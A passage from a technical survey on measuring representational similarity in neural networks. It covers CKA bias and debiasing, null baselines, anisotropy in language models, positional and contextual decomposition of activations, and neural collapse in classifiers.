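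The noise model doesn't explain all of this. A longer text also gives each token more context, which changes the token vectors themselves. Mitra and Kumar found that in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, caption length explained 21% of the variance in cosine similarity for the usual single-token vector and under 1% for the average over tokens.

They also compared solutions to 164 programming problems in four languages. Across four code models, the ratio of the shortest to the longest solution explained 52–75% of the variance in how close the other languages seemed to Python. They attribute Python's apparent closeness to its short token sequences, but their formula predicts the opposite, since shorter sequences lower the cosine. The correlation does fit the formula, because a ratio near 1 means the Python solution was not much shorter than the rest.

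### Centred kernel alignment and its bias

Mitra and Kumar recommend CKA, the cosine between two networks' centred Gram matrices, in place of the cosine of averages. If the two matrices are K and K′, then

CKA = tr(KK′)/√(tr(K²)·tr(K′²)).

The numerator of CKA is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the two similarity matrices. CKA is high when the same pairs of inputs have similar representations in both networks, and also when both matrices are nearly diagonal.

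Suppose two unrelated networks have d and d′ neurons, all with independent random activations of variance 1. The diagonal entries of K are about d, and the others are about √d in size with random signs. In the numerator, the n diagonal products add up to ndd′, while the off-diagonal products nearly cancel. In the denominator nothing cancels, because the entries are squared, and tr(K²) is about nd² + n²d. This gives

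CKA ≈ 1/√((1 + n/d)(1 + n/d′)),

a formula that appears in Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 neurons in each network, unrelated networks score 0.80. With three inputs they score 0.999. Mitra and Kumar computed CKA over the tokens that a sentence and its translation have in common, sometimes as few as three, and mention no correction. Their average of 0.9997 for Mistral-7B is therefore very weak evidence that the model represents the two languages alike.

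*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) tested this on random matrices. It compared a fixed 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with other 1,024-row matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. By the formula, the score should rise from 0.07 at 10 columns to 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.71 at 250,000. It cannot exceed 0.71 here because the fixed matrix has only 1,024 columns. The ordinary score did rise steeply with the number of columns, while a debiased version stayed at zero.

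The debiased version sets the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero, then centres them with slightly adjusted weights so that subtracting the means does not reintroduce diagonal terms. The remaining products, all from pairs of different inputs, average to zero for unrelated data, so the score can be slightly negative. The correction for the participation ratio leaves out the diagonal for the same reason.

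Ordinary CKA can rise even as the data get worse. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) compared the language model Qwen3-14B's vectors for 1,024 image captions with an image model's vectors for the images. Adding random noise to the language vectors raised ordinary CKA, and so did shuffling the caption-image pairs. Noise makes a Gram matrix more nearly diagonal, which would explain why it raised the score. Noise lowered debiased CKA for correct pairs and had no consistent effect on it for shuffled pairs.

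Debiasing corrects only for the number of inputs. Chun and colleagues show that if the neurons are also a sample from a larger population, debiased CKA is too low by a factor of about √((1 + (γ−1)/Q)(1 + (γ′−1)/Q′)), where γ and γ′ are the true participation ratios and Q and Q′ are the numbers of neurons sampled. For example, two samples of 200 neurons from the same 300-dimensional representation score about 0.40 instead of 1. Their estimator, which also leaves out products of a neuron with itself, recovered values close to 1.

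Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, report that this estimator stays near its maximum in their simulations with a shared signal, however wide the networks are, and they count this as a failure to remove the bias. But their noise is independent across neurons, so it would average out over an unlimited population, and a value near 1 may be the right answer to the question Chun and colleagues ask. For a language model we normally have every neuron in the layer, so debiased CKA is the natural choice. The neuron correction matters for brain recordings, or when someone has kept only some of a layer's neurons.

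### Choosing a null comparison

The four comparisons below preserve different properties of the data, so each rules out a different explanation.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs in one of two networks | The eigenvalues of both Gram matrices | A score due only to sample size, width and the spread of eigenvalues |
| Random vectors with the original lengths | The length of each vector | Chance alignment, and scores due to a few very long vectors |
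| An untrained network given the same inputs | Architecture and raw inputs | Structure that needs no training |
| Repeated subsamples | The network and the source of the inputs | A component due to a handful of inputs |

Shuffling is the standard null for comparing two networks. Gröger and colleagues recompute the score for a few hundred shuffles, treat the 95th percentile as zero, and rescale so that the maximum remains 1. If the reported number is the best score over all pairs of layers, they apply the same shuffle to every layer and take the best score each time, because searching more layers raises the maximum by chance. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, which earlier work had found to grow more alike as the models improved. The correlation between CKA and language performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between nearest-neighbour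 overlap and language performance stayed near 0.85. Nearest-neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level, k/(n−1) for k neighbours and n inputs. Among the 2,048 texts that Wolfram and Schein used, two unrelated layers would share an average of about 0.05 neighbours out of ten for each text, compared with seven in the Llama and Gemma example.

Fully shuffling the inputs breaks every correspondence between two networks, including uninteresting ones. Their similarity can exceed the shuffled baseline because both respond to text length, and in that case we should shuffle only among texts of similar length, as Liu and Shu did. When inputs come in groups, such as several sentences from one document, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling within groups or moving whole groups. For a single similarity matrix, reordering the inputs is useless because it leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so we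 have to shuffle each neuron's values separately across inputs, as in parallel analysis.

Replacing each vector with a random one of the same length reveals a problem that shuffling misses. If the same token's vector is far longer than the rest in both networks, one direction dominates both centred Gram matrices, and ordinary CKA approaches 1 even when the vectors point in random directions. Shuffling moves the long vector to a different row in one network, which lowers the shuffled score and makes the real one look significant. Cosines don't depend on length, so for them this null is a set of random unit vectors. Any shared mean direction easily produces a score above that null, so such a score is weak evidence.

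Matching more properties of real data doesn't always make random data realistic. Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with brain scans of people viewing 720 images. When they replaced the scans with independent random numbers that had the same mean and spread at each brain location, the results matched those for plain random numbers but not those for shuffled scans. Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA detects a general pattern of brain activity. A simpler explanation is that activity at different brain locations is correlated, which lowers the effective number of columns, and independent random numbers lack that correlation.

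Comparison with an untrained network tests for the background similarity that ReLU layers and attention produce, and for blocks already present in the raw inputs. The untrained network should have the same architecture and initialization scale as the trained one, and several random seeds are better than one. This comparison can't rule out artefacts that develop during training, such as a few very large coordinates that dominate every cosine, so a component that appears only after training may still be unrelated to the content of the inputs.

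Repeated subsamples can give consistent scores even when those scores are biased. In the random-matrix test with 1,024 columns in each matrix, two halves of the inputs would each score about 0.67, while the full set scores 0.50. Comparing subsamples of several sizes helps reveal this bias because the score changes with sample size. Subsampling neurons can also provide a test with a known answer. Chun and colleagues split the electrodes in one region of a monkey's visual cortex into two sets, which should score 1 on average. Ordinary and debiased CKA both scored well below 1, by an amount that depended on the number of electrodes used.

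## Shared directions measured in language models

Unlike for random vectors and shuffled data, the expected structure of the similarity matrix is not known in advance for trained language models. Their matrices also tend to have a much stronger background than chance would produce, and researchers disagree about the cause.

### How alike unrelated inputs are

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found anisotropy in every layer of the early language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Representations of the same word in different contexts were still more similar than representations of different words, but became much less similar in the upper layers.

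Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, including the recent Qwen3 and SmolLM3. They ran 1,012 sentences in ten languages through each model and averaged the cosine similarity of 5,000 random pairs of single-token vectors. At the layer where each model mixed the languages most, the average was between 0.86 and 0.99. In most models it rose quickly after the input, stayed high through the middle of the network and fell sharply in the last two layers. In XGLM-4.5B, however, it dipped to 0.57 partway through.

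If the mean off-diagonal cosine is c, the top component of S accounts for at least a fraction c of the sum of the eigenvalues, so a mean of 0.99 guarantees at least 99%. This follows because the top eigenvalue is at least xᵀSx for any vector x of length one, and when the entries of x are equal, xᵀSx is n times the average entry of S.

Other measurements vary more widely, partly because they use different vectors. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) averages over all the tokens of a program. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares unrelated questions, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the last hidden states of different prompts. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) examines input embedding tables, which hold one vector for each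 vocabulary token before any layer has processed it.

| Source | Vectors and layers | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Holmström and colleagues | Single tokens, at the layer that mixes languages most; 21 models | 0.86–0.99 |
| Diera and colleagues | Averages over a program's tokens, every layer; three code models | 0.74–0.98 |
| *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* | Unrelated questions | Above 0.90 in several Qwen models |
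| *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* | Last hidden state of each prompt, every layer except the last | About 0.2 in Llama and Mistral, 0.8 in Pythia |
| Wagh and Singh | Mamba-130M's state after the last token; ten unrelated sentences | 0.9999 |
| Wagh and Singh | Averages of Mamba-130M's outputs; the same ten sentences | 0.453 |
| Shravan | Input embedding tables; six models | 0.01–0.45 |

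Averaging over tokens may explain much of the gap between the Llama model's cosine of 0.2 and the 0.74 to 0.97 that Diera and colleagues measured for CodeLlama. Under the earlier noise model, a cosine of 0.2 between single tokens becomes 0.96 between averages of 100 tokens. Cosines also depend on whether the vectors come from one text or several. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* notes that an earlier study found cosines rising through the layers of Llama, but that study compared tokens within the same prompt, which influence one another through attention.

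Diera and colleagues also report the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. This ratio adds little to the mean cosine, because the mean cosine equals the square of the ratio when all vectors have the same length. For StarEncoder, the ratio ranges from 0.97 to 0.99 and its square from 0.94 to 0.98, the same range as the cosines.

To compare models with different backgrounds, *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* subtracts μ, the average cosine between unrelated questions, from each cosine and divides the result by 1 − μ. If μ is 0.9, a cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.5. This adjustment removes the background exactly only if every vector has the same shared fraction, as in the five-vector example.

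### What a high mean cosine hides

Two models can have the same mean cosine but very different similarity matrices. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have a mean cosine of 0.99. Holmström and colleagues centred the vectors and counted how many components were needed to reach 98% of the variance. OPT-6.7B needed 3,477 of its 4,096 components, so it has little low-rank structure apart from the shared mean direction. Qwen3-8B needed two, the smallest number their procedure can return.

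The low count may be due more to the lengths of the vectors than to their directions, because Holmström and colleagues did not scale the vectors to length one before centring them. If vectors point nearly the same way but differ in length, subtracting the average leaves each with a positive or negative amount of the shared direction. With a mean cosine of 0.99 and lengths whose standard deviation equals their mean, this leftover makes up 98% of the centred variance. Scaling the vectors first would show whether Qwen3 really has a second strong component.

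The large components contain almost no information about which language a sentence is in. At many layers of BLOOM-7.1B, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, a linear classifier identified the language no better than chance when given only those components, but was 96–99% accurate when given the remaining directions, which hold under 2% of the variance. A component can therefore account for nearly all of S while containing little information about an obvious property of the input.

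High cosines also don't prevent comparisons between inputs. One of Holmström and colleagues' scores measures how many other languages appear among each token's five nearest neighbours. Centring changed this score by only 0.003 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3 and SmolLM3, which are among the most anisotropic of the 21 models, were also the best at applying what they learned from English examples to other languages.

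Mamba's final states are even more alike, since a cosine of 0.9999 is an angle of only 0.8 degrees. Wagh and Singh trained a classifier on these states to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and it gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. They conclude that its input was effectively constant, but judging by their other results, the tiny differences between the states contain some information. The same type of classifier, also using the final states, reached 79% on SST-2, a test of positive and negative film reviews on which a constant answer would score about 50%. On STS-B, cosines between final states matched human ratings of sentence similarity slightly better than cosines between averaged outputs did, though both rank correlations were weak, at 0.28 and 0.24.

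### Token frequency

The oldest explanation involves rare tokens. A language model predicts the next token by comparing its final activation vector h with an output vector for each token. Each training step moves the correct token's output vector towards h and all the others away from it. Rare tokens are almost never correct, so their output vectors mostly move away. Many models use the same table for input and output (tied embeddings), so their rare tokens' input vectors move in the same way. *Shrink the longest* (2025) attributes this account to Gao and colleagues (2019) and presents it as a partial explanation.

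By itself, the push doesn't shift the average embedding, because the moves towards and away from h cancel over the whole vocabulary. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) traces the shift to Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam divides each vector's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, and for embeddings this average is roughly proportional to the token's frequency. Suppose a step would move one common token by 1 towards h and 100 rare tokens by 0.01 each away from it. If each rare token is a hundredth as frequent as the common one, Adam makes the rare tokens' moves ten times larger relative to the common token's. The rare tokens move away by 10 in total and the common one towards h by 1, so the average drifts away from h. Coupled Adam gives all tokens the same divisor, so the moves cancel again.

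Shravan's measurements partly fit this account. Three of the models, SmolLM2-135M, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, belong to families with tied embeddings, and their embedding tables have mean cosines of 0.45, 0.13 and 0.06. Two models with separate tables, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, have mean cosines of 0.02 and 0.01. But these two models are also far larger, so size could explain the difference.

The same numbers are evidence against frequency as a direct explanation of the background in deeper layers. Qwen3-32B's input table has almost no shared direction, while the smaller Qwen3 models reach 0.99 in their middle layers. If models of different sizes behave alike, the layers must add nearly all of the background.

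(Shravan singles out GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than most of the others, because its average embedding is that much longer. But this length depends on the scale of the whole table. The model's mean cosine is only 0.05.)

### Attention

*Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) found anisotropy in language models that build their word vectors from characters, and in image and audio models, so rare words can't be the whole cause. It also found anisotropy in untrained transformer layers, though that experiment leaves out the effects of training. A later version, *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024), links anisotropy to sharp attention, in which a token attends to only a few others. The proposed explanation is that sharp attention requires large attention scores, which training produces by changing the geometry of the activation vectors.

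In the theory of untrained networks, by contrast, cosines rise when attention is nearly uniform. Both accounts could be right at different stages of training, but they are different hypotheses about how attention causes anisotropy.

*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary Llama models, whose tokens can't attend to later ones, with versions that could attend in both directions. The vectors for randomly chosen words were more similar in the two-way versions, in every layer. Averaging over more tokens would have this effect, but the two-way versions had also had extra training on a new task, which could have raised the similarity by itself.

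Anisotropy also occurs in models without attention layers, such as ELMo, which uses recurrent networks, and Mamba, which uses a different kind of recurrence. Wagh and Singh suggest that Mamba writes every token into its state through a shared projection biased towards one direction, and that the state decays slowly enough for this bias to build up. They have not tested this explanation on the weights. When they made each new write partly perpendicular to the current state, without retraining, the mean cosine stayed at 0.9999.

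### Training dynamics and syntax

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, argue that training reinforces directions that are already strong. They picture the vectors for related words as points on a curved surface. The surface is almost flat near any point, so a small step of length t produces a displacement of about t along the flat (tangent) directions and only about t² from curvature. A layer's weight update is proportional to its input, so the tangent directions get larger updates, later activations depend on them more, and the difference grows.

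The argument depends on vectors staying close to their usual positions, which the researchers checked by tracking embeddings during training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved around less than those of rare tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance from the token's average position. In two sizes of EuroBERT, the correlations were −0.2 and 0.1.

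The main test measured how much of the gradient lay along the leading components of the activations from the first 30% of training in ten models. Early in training, these directions typically contained at least ten times as much of the gradient as an equal number of perpendicular directions. In EuroBERT-610m's last layer, the ratio fell from 21 early in training to 1.6 late in training.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The measured gradient is a sum of centred activation vectors, each multiplied by an error signal. Even if the error signals were random, the sum would be largest in the directions where the activations vary most, so a large ratio doesn't show that training created those directions. Centring is also a problem because it removes the shared mean direction, which produces the high cosines.

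The argument about syntax is theoretical. Earlier work showed that a linear map of activation vectors can recover the distances between words in a sentence's grammatical tree, so grammar may occupy some of the prominent directions. This would help explain components that distinguish tokens. How grammar could explain a direction that all tokens share is less clear, and image models are also anisotropic, even though images have no grammar.

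The evidence for token frequency mostly concerns the embedding tables, and the evidence for averaging mostly concerns tokens in the same text. None of these explanations has been decisively tested for the 0.99 in the middle layers of recent models, where a few unusually large coordinates may also be responsible. Holmström and colleagues suggest training otherwise identical models with and without Coupled Adam. If the background in the middle layers remained with Coupled Adam, token frequency would be a poor explanation for it.

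### Splitting activations by position and text

Whatever causes the shared mean direction, L usually contains more than that. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, divide the rest according to where a token is and which text it comes from. They write the activation vector at position t of text c as

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t).

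Here μ is the average over all texts and positions. The positional part pos(t) is the average over texts at position t, minus μ. The context part ctx(c) is the average over positions in text c, minus μ. The residual is what remains. Statisticians call the same split, applied to single numbers, a two-way analysis of variance.

For example, suppose a neuron has the values 5 and 3 at the two positions of one text, and 9 and 3 in another. The overall average is 5. The first position averages 7, so its part is +2, and the first text averages 4, so its part is −1. The overall average and these two parts add up to 6, but the actual value at the first position of the first text is 5, which leaves a residual of −1.

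Song and Zhong applied this at every layer of four models, using about 6,400 texts of 512 tokens. They left out the first token, a common attention sink, because it distorts the plots. The table gives averages over layers for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

| Model | Rank of positional part | Relative norm | Context cosine, same document | Context cosine, different documents | Cosine between position and context |
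|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| BERT | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM-560M | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The rank comes from ScreeNOT. All four models need only about ten directions for more than 500 positions.

The relative norm is the largest singular value of the positional part divided by that of all the centred vectors. A value near 1 means the strongest component after centring is mostly positional, but a value of 0.84, for example, does not mean position accounts for 84% of the variance. In GPT-2 the value starts at 1.00, is still 0.97 at layer 8, and drops to 0.08 at the final layer. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to its input, which explains the high starting value. Llama 2 instead supplies position inside the attention layers, and its value is 0.04 at the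 input and about 0.15 for most of the remaining layers measured.

Song and Zhong also report the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For Llama 2 on OpenWebText, it is between 1.00 and 1.05 at every measured layer except the first and last. So although Llama 2's rank is about 9, one component holds at least 95% of the positional variance in these layers, and the other eight or so are detectable but small. In GPT-2, the stable rank is about 2.

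The context vectors form clear blocks on a heatmap, one for each document. Song and Zhong interpret the blocks as topics. But passages from one document also share an author, a format and recurring names, and any of these could contribute to the 0.44.

The last column shows whether position and context use separate directions. They nearly do in GPT-2 and BERT. Llama 2's value of 0.19 is above the random baseline of about 0.1 that Song and Zhong give, and it rises to 0.32 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This single baseline is also too high for Llama 2, because random cosines in its 4,096 dimensions should be less than half as large as in GPT-2's 768.

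### Why smoothness forces low rank

Neighbouring positions have similar positional vectors, and the similarity changes gradually with distance. Song and Zhong prove that this alone forces the table of positional cosines to be close to low-rank. Let G be that table for T positions. For any whole numbers k (up to T) and m, there is a table of rank at most k whose distance from G, in operator norm and divided by T, is at most

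6/(8k)ᵐ × (the largest m-th order difference in G).

The first-order difference at row t and column t′ is T² times

G(t, t′) − G(t−1, t′) − G(t, t′−1) + G(t−1, t′−1).

Repeating the operation gives the higher orders. To avoid artificial jumps at the edges, Song and Zhong first extend G with its mirror image.

The low-rank table consists of slow cosine waves over the positions. Any table can be written as a sum of waves, and fast waves change a lot from one position to the next. If G changes slowly, its fast waves must be weak, so dropping them changes G little. Keeping k waves leaves a table of rank at most k. With k = 10 and m = 2, the factor in front is 6/6,400, or about 0.001, and doubling k divides it by four.

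The theorem can't apply to a matrix with a true bright diagonal. If G had 1 on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, with T = 512, the first-order difference on the diagonal would be 2 × 512² × 0.4, or about 210,000, which would make the bound useless. The positional table is smooth because each of its vectors is an average over thousands of texts, which removes almost everything specific to one token. The theorem therefore explains part of L in a table where averaging has already removed D.

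It also doesn't explain why positions should vary smoothly, which seems to depend on the training data. Song and Zhong trained a small transformer on addition problems written as strings of digits, and its positional table had visible breaks. Ten low frequencies accounted for about half of that table, compared with over 99% in GPT-2. The character-position vectors in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a later model, also vary smoothly, as described earlier.

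The positional part hardly depends on the text's content. In BLOOM, it stayed low-rank and smooth even for sequences of random tokens. It still reflects a real property of the input, the token's position, and the models appear to use it. In over 43% of GPT-2's attention heads, the part of the attention score that comes from position (together with the overall mean) is highest at the token's own position for more than 80% of positions. Smoothness makes nearby positions score highly too, which would help explain why many heads attend mostly to neighbouring tokens.

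### How these parts would fill L and D

Song and Zhong decompose the vectors into a mean, position, context and residual, rather than splitting a full similarity matrix into a low-rank part L and a diagonal part D. Presumably, the mean, position and context make up L, and the residual makes up D.

Suppose the four parts of every vector are orthogonal and account for 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 of its squared length, in the order of the formula. Suppose also that the residuals of different vectors are orthogonal. The cosines are then as follows.

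| Pair of tokens | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Same text, neighbouring positions | 0.8 |
| Different texts, same position | 0.7 |
| Same text, positions with unrelated vectors | 0.6 |
| Different texts, positions with unrelated vectors | 0.5 |
| A token with itself | 1 |

On a heatmap sorted by text and then by position, this would appear as a uniform background with a faint block for each text, bands for nearby positions and a bright diagonal. The rank of L would be at most one for the mean, plus about eleven for position in a model like GPT-2, plus one for each text. This limit holds even if the mean, position and text parts are not orthogonal, because they still lie in the same small set of directions. Orthogonality only lets each cosine be written as a sum of separate terms, one for each part.

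The sample determines which parts end up in L. If we take one token from each text, no two tokens share a context vector, though similar texts have similar ones, so most of the context part moves into D. If all the tokens are at the same position, they have the same positional part, which merges with the mean. The same happens to the context part if all the tokens come from a single text. Two researchers who sample tokens differently could therefore get quite different backgrounds from the same layer of the same model.

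The inference is weakest at the residual. Song and Zhong studied the residual very little, but they note that it is not negligible and contains information about the particular token. Two occurrences of "the" would then have similar residuals, and their similarity belongs in L. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. It splits the variance of hidden states by the task the context implies and by the current token, and late in the context these two account for most of the variance. When the current token explains that much, repeated tokens will produce their own blocks in the similarity matrix.

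A second problem is that attention that averages over tokens makes neighbouring tokens of a text similar, which creates a band around the diagonal of the similarity matrix. Hardly any of this band appears in the positional part, because the contents of different texts cancel when we average over texts. Whatever the context part doesn't capture stays in the residual, so the residual is not diagonal even though no token repeats.

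We can easily check for both problems by computing the cosines among the residuals alone and seeing whether any stand out for repeated tokens or for neighbours. If the off-diagonal values are about as small as the cosines between random vectors, calling the residual D is reasonable.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) divides each hidden state into four orthogonal components, ordered by how close they are to the model's prediction. It removes the component closest to the prediction, then the directions in which the remainders differ most between prompts, and then repeats the second step on what is left. The method guarantees that the components are orthogonal, whereas in Song and Zhong's split orthogonality is a finding about the model. The second and third steps subtract the average over prompts before finding their directions, so a shared mean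 direction can stay in the final remainder. The remainder's cosine similarity matrix would then be far from diagonal.

### Diagonal plus low rank in attention weights

Song and Zhong do report a structure of the form "low rank plus diagonal", but in a different matrix. An attention head computes its score for two tokens as hᵀWh′, where W combines the head's query and key weights. W has one row and one column for each neuron, not for each input. They find that in many heads of GPT-2 and BERT,

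W ≈ VLVᵀ + D + noise,

where the columns of V are about 20 leading directions of the positional part. To show this, they set the diagonal of W aside, rotated the rest to line up with the positional directions, and removed the small entries. The large entries that survived were concentrated among the first 20 or so directions.

The low-rank term has been interpreted as comparing positions and the diagonal term as comparing content. If D were a multiple of the identity, its contribution to the score would be a multiple of hᵀh′, the inner product of the two activation vectors. The head would then give high scores to tokens with similar vectors, which would help it find an earlier occurrence of the same word.

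This is evidence about how a head may use similarities between activations, but it doesn't show that the similarities themselves have a diagonal-plus-low-rank form, because the same W could act on activations with any Gram matrix.

The noise term must also be large. Each GPT-2 head has 64 query and key dimensions, so W has rank at most 64. The diagonal term has 768 nonzero entries, so its rank is 768, and the positional term has rank 20. The noise must therefore have rank at least 768 − 64 − 20 = 684 and cancel the diagonal term in most directions.

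## Class means and dominant images in image classifiers

Researchers have traced much of L in image classifiers to two sources. In the last layer, L largely reflects the classes that the network has learned to tell apart by late in training. In the hidden layers of very wide or very deep networks, the strongest component of L can come from a few images that share a background colour.

### Neural collapse

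The last layer of an image classifier produces an activation vector for each image, and a linear classifier computes a score for each class from that vector. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens to these vectors when training continues after the network classifies almost every training image correctly. The training loss is still above zero at that point, because it keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, so the weights keep changing. They trained 480 networks of three architectures on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, with equal numbers of images per class. Four things happened together, which they named neural collapse:

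1. The vectors for training images of the same class gathered at their mean.
2. The class means, after centring, approached equal lengths and equal angles.
3. The classifier's weights for each class became proportional to that class's centred mean.
4. The classifier's decision came down to picking the class with the nearest mean.

Papyan and colleagues prove that the last two follow from the first two if the linear classifier is optimal for its activations. Only the first two affect S, since S doesn't depend on the classifier's weights.

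If the centred means of K classes all have the same length and every pair is separated by the same angle, the cosine between any two is −1/(K−1), or about −0.11 for ten classes. The means are then the corners of a regular simplex, which generalises the equilateral triangle and the regular tetrahedron.

Suppose the collapse is complete and each class has the same number of images. After centring, two images of the same class have cosine 1 and two of different classes have cosine −1/(K−1), so the similarity matrix over n images is

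S = K/(K−1)·B − 1/(K−1)·J,

where B has a 1 wherever two images belong to the same class and 0 elsewhere. On a heatmap sorted by class, this is K solid squares on a faintly negative background. The matrix has K−1 eigenvalues equal to n/(K−1), and the rest are zero. For 1,000 images in ten classes, that means nine eigenvalues of 111. The diagonal is no brighter than the squares around it, because D is zero.

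Taking the K class means as the rows instead gives

S = K/(K−1)·I − 1/(K−1)·J,

which looks like a bright diagonal on an almost empty background. So the same activations can give a matrix that is all blocks or one that seems to be all diagonal, depending on whether each row is an image or a class. What distinguishes one class mean from the others is shared by every image in that class.

The K−1 nonzero eigenvalues are all equal, so PCA will not return one component per class, but the blocks of the similarity matrix still show which images belong to the same class.

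### What the angles show

As shown earlier, centring any K orthogonal vectors of equal length also gives cosines of −1/(K−1), so the negative cosines don't show that the network made the class means point away from each other. In quantum classifiers, the class means tend to become orthogonal. *Empirical Study of Observable Sets in Multiclass Quantum Classification* (2026) treats this as equivalent to ordinary neural collapse because subtracting the overall mean turns the orthogonal arrangement into the usual one.

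The average cosine is even less informative. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that if K centred vectors have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is −1/(K−1) whatever their arrangement. For example, ten class means spaced evenly around a circle have cosines ranging from 0.81 to −1. Their average is still −0.11, although they span only two dimensions and a simplex would span nine. In an earlier version of the work, Abrahao mistakenly took an average of about −0.10 among ten groups of words as a sign of an emerging simplex. Random groupings of the same words give averages just as close to −0.11.

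This objection does not undermine Papyan and colleagues' evidence. They found that the standard deviation of the cosines across pairs of classes fell towards zero during training, and that the lengths of the centred means became more equal. However, with few classes and many dimensions, even random directions have nearly equal angles between them. Ten random directions in 512 dimensions have cosines within about 0.04 of −0.11 after centring, so the spread of the cosines has to be well below 0.04 to be very informative.

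The shrinking spread within classes is the more telling result, because random directions would not make images of one class share a vector. This spread is usually measured by tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K, where Σ_W is the covariance of the activations around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, and † is the pseudoinverse. In effect, the measure divides the spread within classes by the spread between them. But the pseudoinverse is zero outside the K−1 dimensions that the centred means span, so the measure leaves out any spread perpendicular to all of them. If half of every image's squared length were private to that image and lay in those other directions, the measure would be zero while D was ½I. The cosines between images of the same class are therefore also worth checking when studying S.

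### When collapse happens

Most explanations use a simplified model in which training can set the last-layer activations freely. Under certain assumptions, the arrangement with the lowest loss is the collapsed simplex, and at every other point where the gradient is zero, the loss still falls in some direction. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026) notes that the predicted arrangement depends on the constraints, the regularisation and how evenly the data are split among the classes.

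*CÆNL* (2026) summarises results for more realistic models. In some deep versions of the simplified model, lower-rank arrangements beat the simplex, but for certain regularised ResNets and transformers the best solution is approximately collapsed, and more closely so in deeper networks. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) argues that in networks trained on modular arithmetic, such as addition on a clock face, the geometry of the task governs the representations. The prediction of K−1 dimensions is therefore for balanced classification, and other tasks may well give a different rank.

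The training algorithm also matters, though perhaps less for S than one would think. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained about 3,900 small networks. They conclude that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam lead to neural collapse, but that AdamW, a variant of Adam, does not. Adam and AdamW differ in how they apply weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step.

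Their explanation concerns the sum of the classifier's weight vectors over all classes. The centred class means sum to zero, so the weight vectors can match them only if they also sum to zero. Under the usual loss, the gradients for the different classes cancel in this sum, so with SGD only weight decay acts on it and the sum shrinks to zero. Adam rescales the steps to roughly equal size, so with ten classes, one step up no longer balances nine steps down. (The same rescaling causes the drift of token embeddings described earlier.) Adam adds the weight decay before rescaling, which can eventually reverse the imbalance. AdamW applies it separately, and the sum settles at a nonzero value.

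All of this concerns the classifier's weights. The table gives the final measurements for the run whose classifier best matched the class means, among runs with over 99% training accuracy. Lower values mean stronger collapse.

| Training algorithm | Spread within classes | Deviation from a simplex | Mismatch between classifier and means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
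| AdamW | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

The AdamW network has the lowest values in the two columns that determine S, a result Zhao and colleagues call partial collapse. AdamW does not always do so well. In another comparison, its spread within classes was 0.20, against 0.04 for Adam. But a network trained with AdamW can evidently have a similarity matrix as collapsed as any other. The proof for AdamW doesn't contradict this, since it applies to a simplified version of the algorithm, with the activations fixed in the collapsed arrangement and only the classifier still training.

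None of the measures ever reached exactly zero, so real matrices keep some diagonal component.

### Collapse and accuracy

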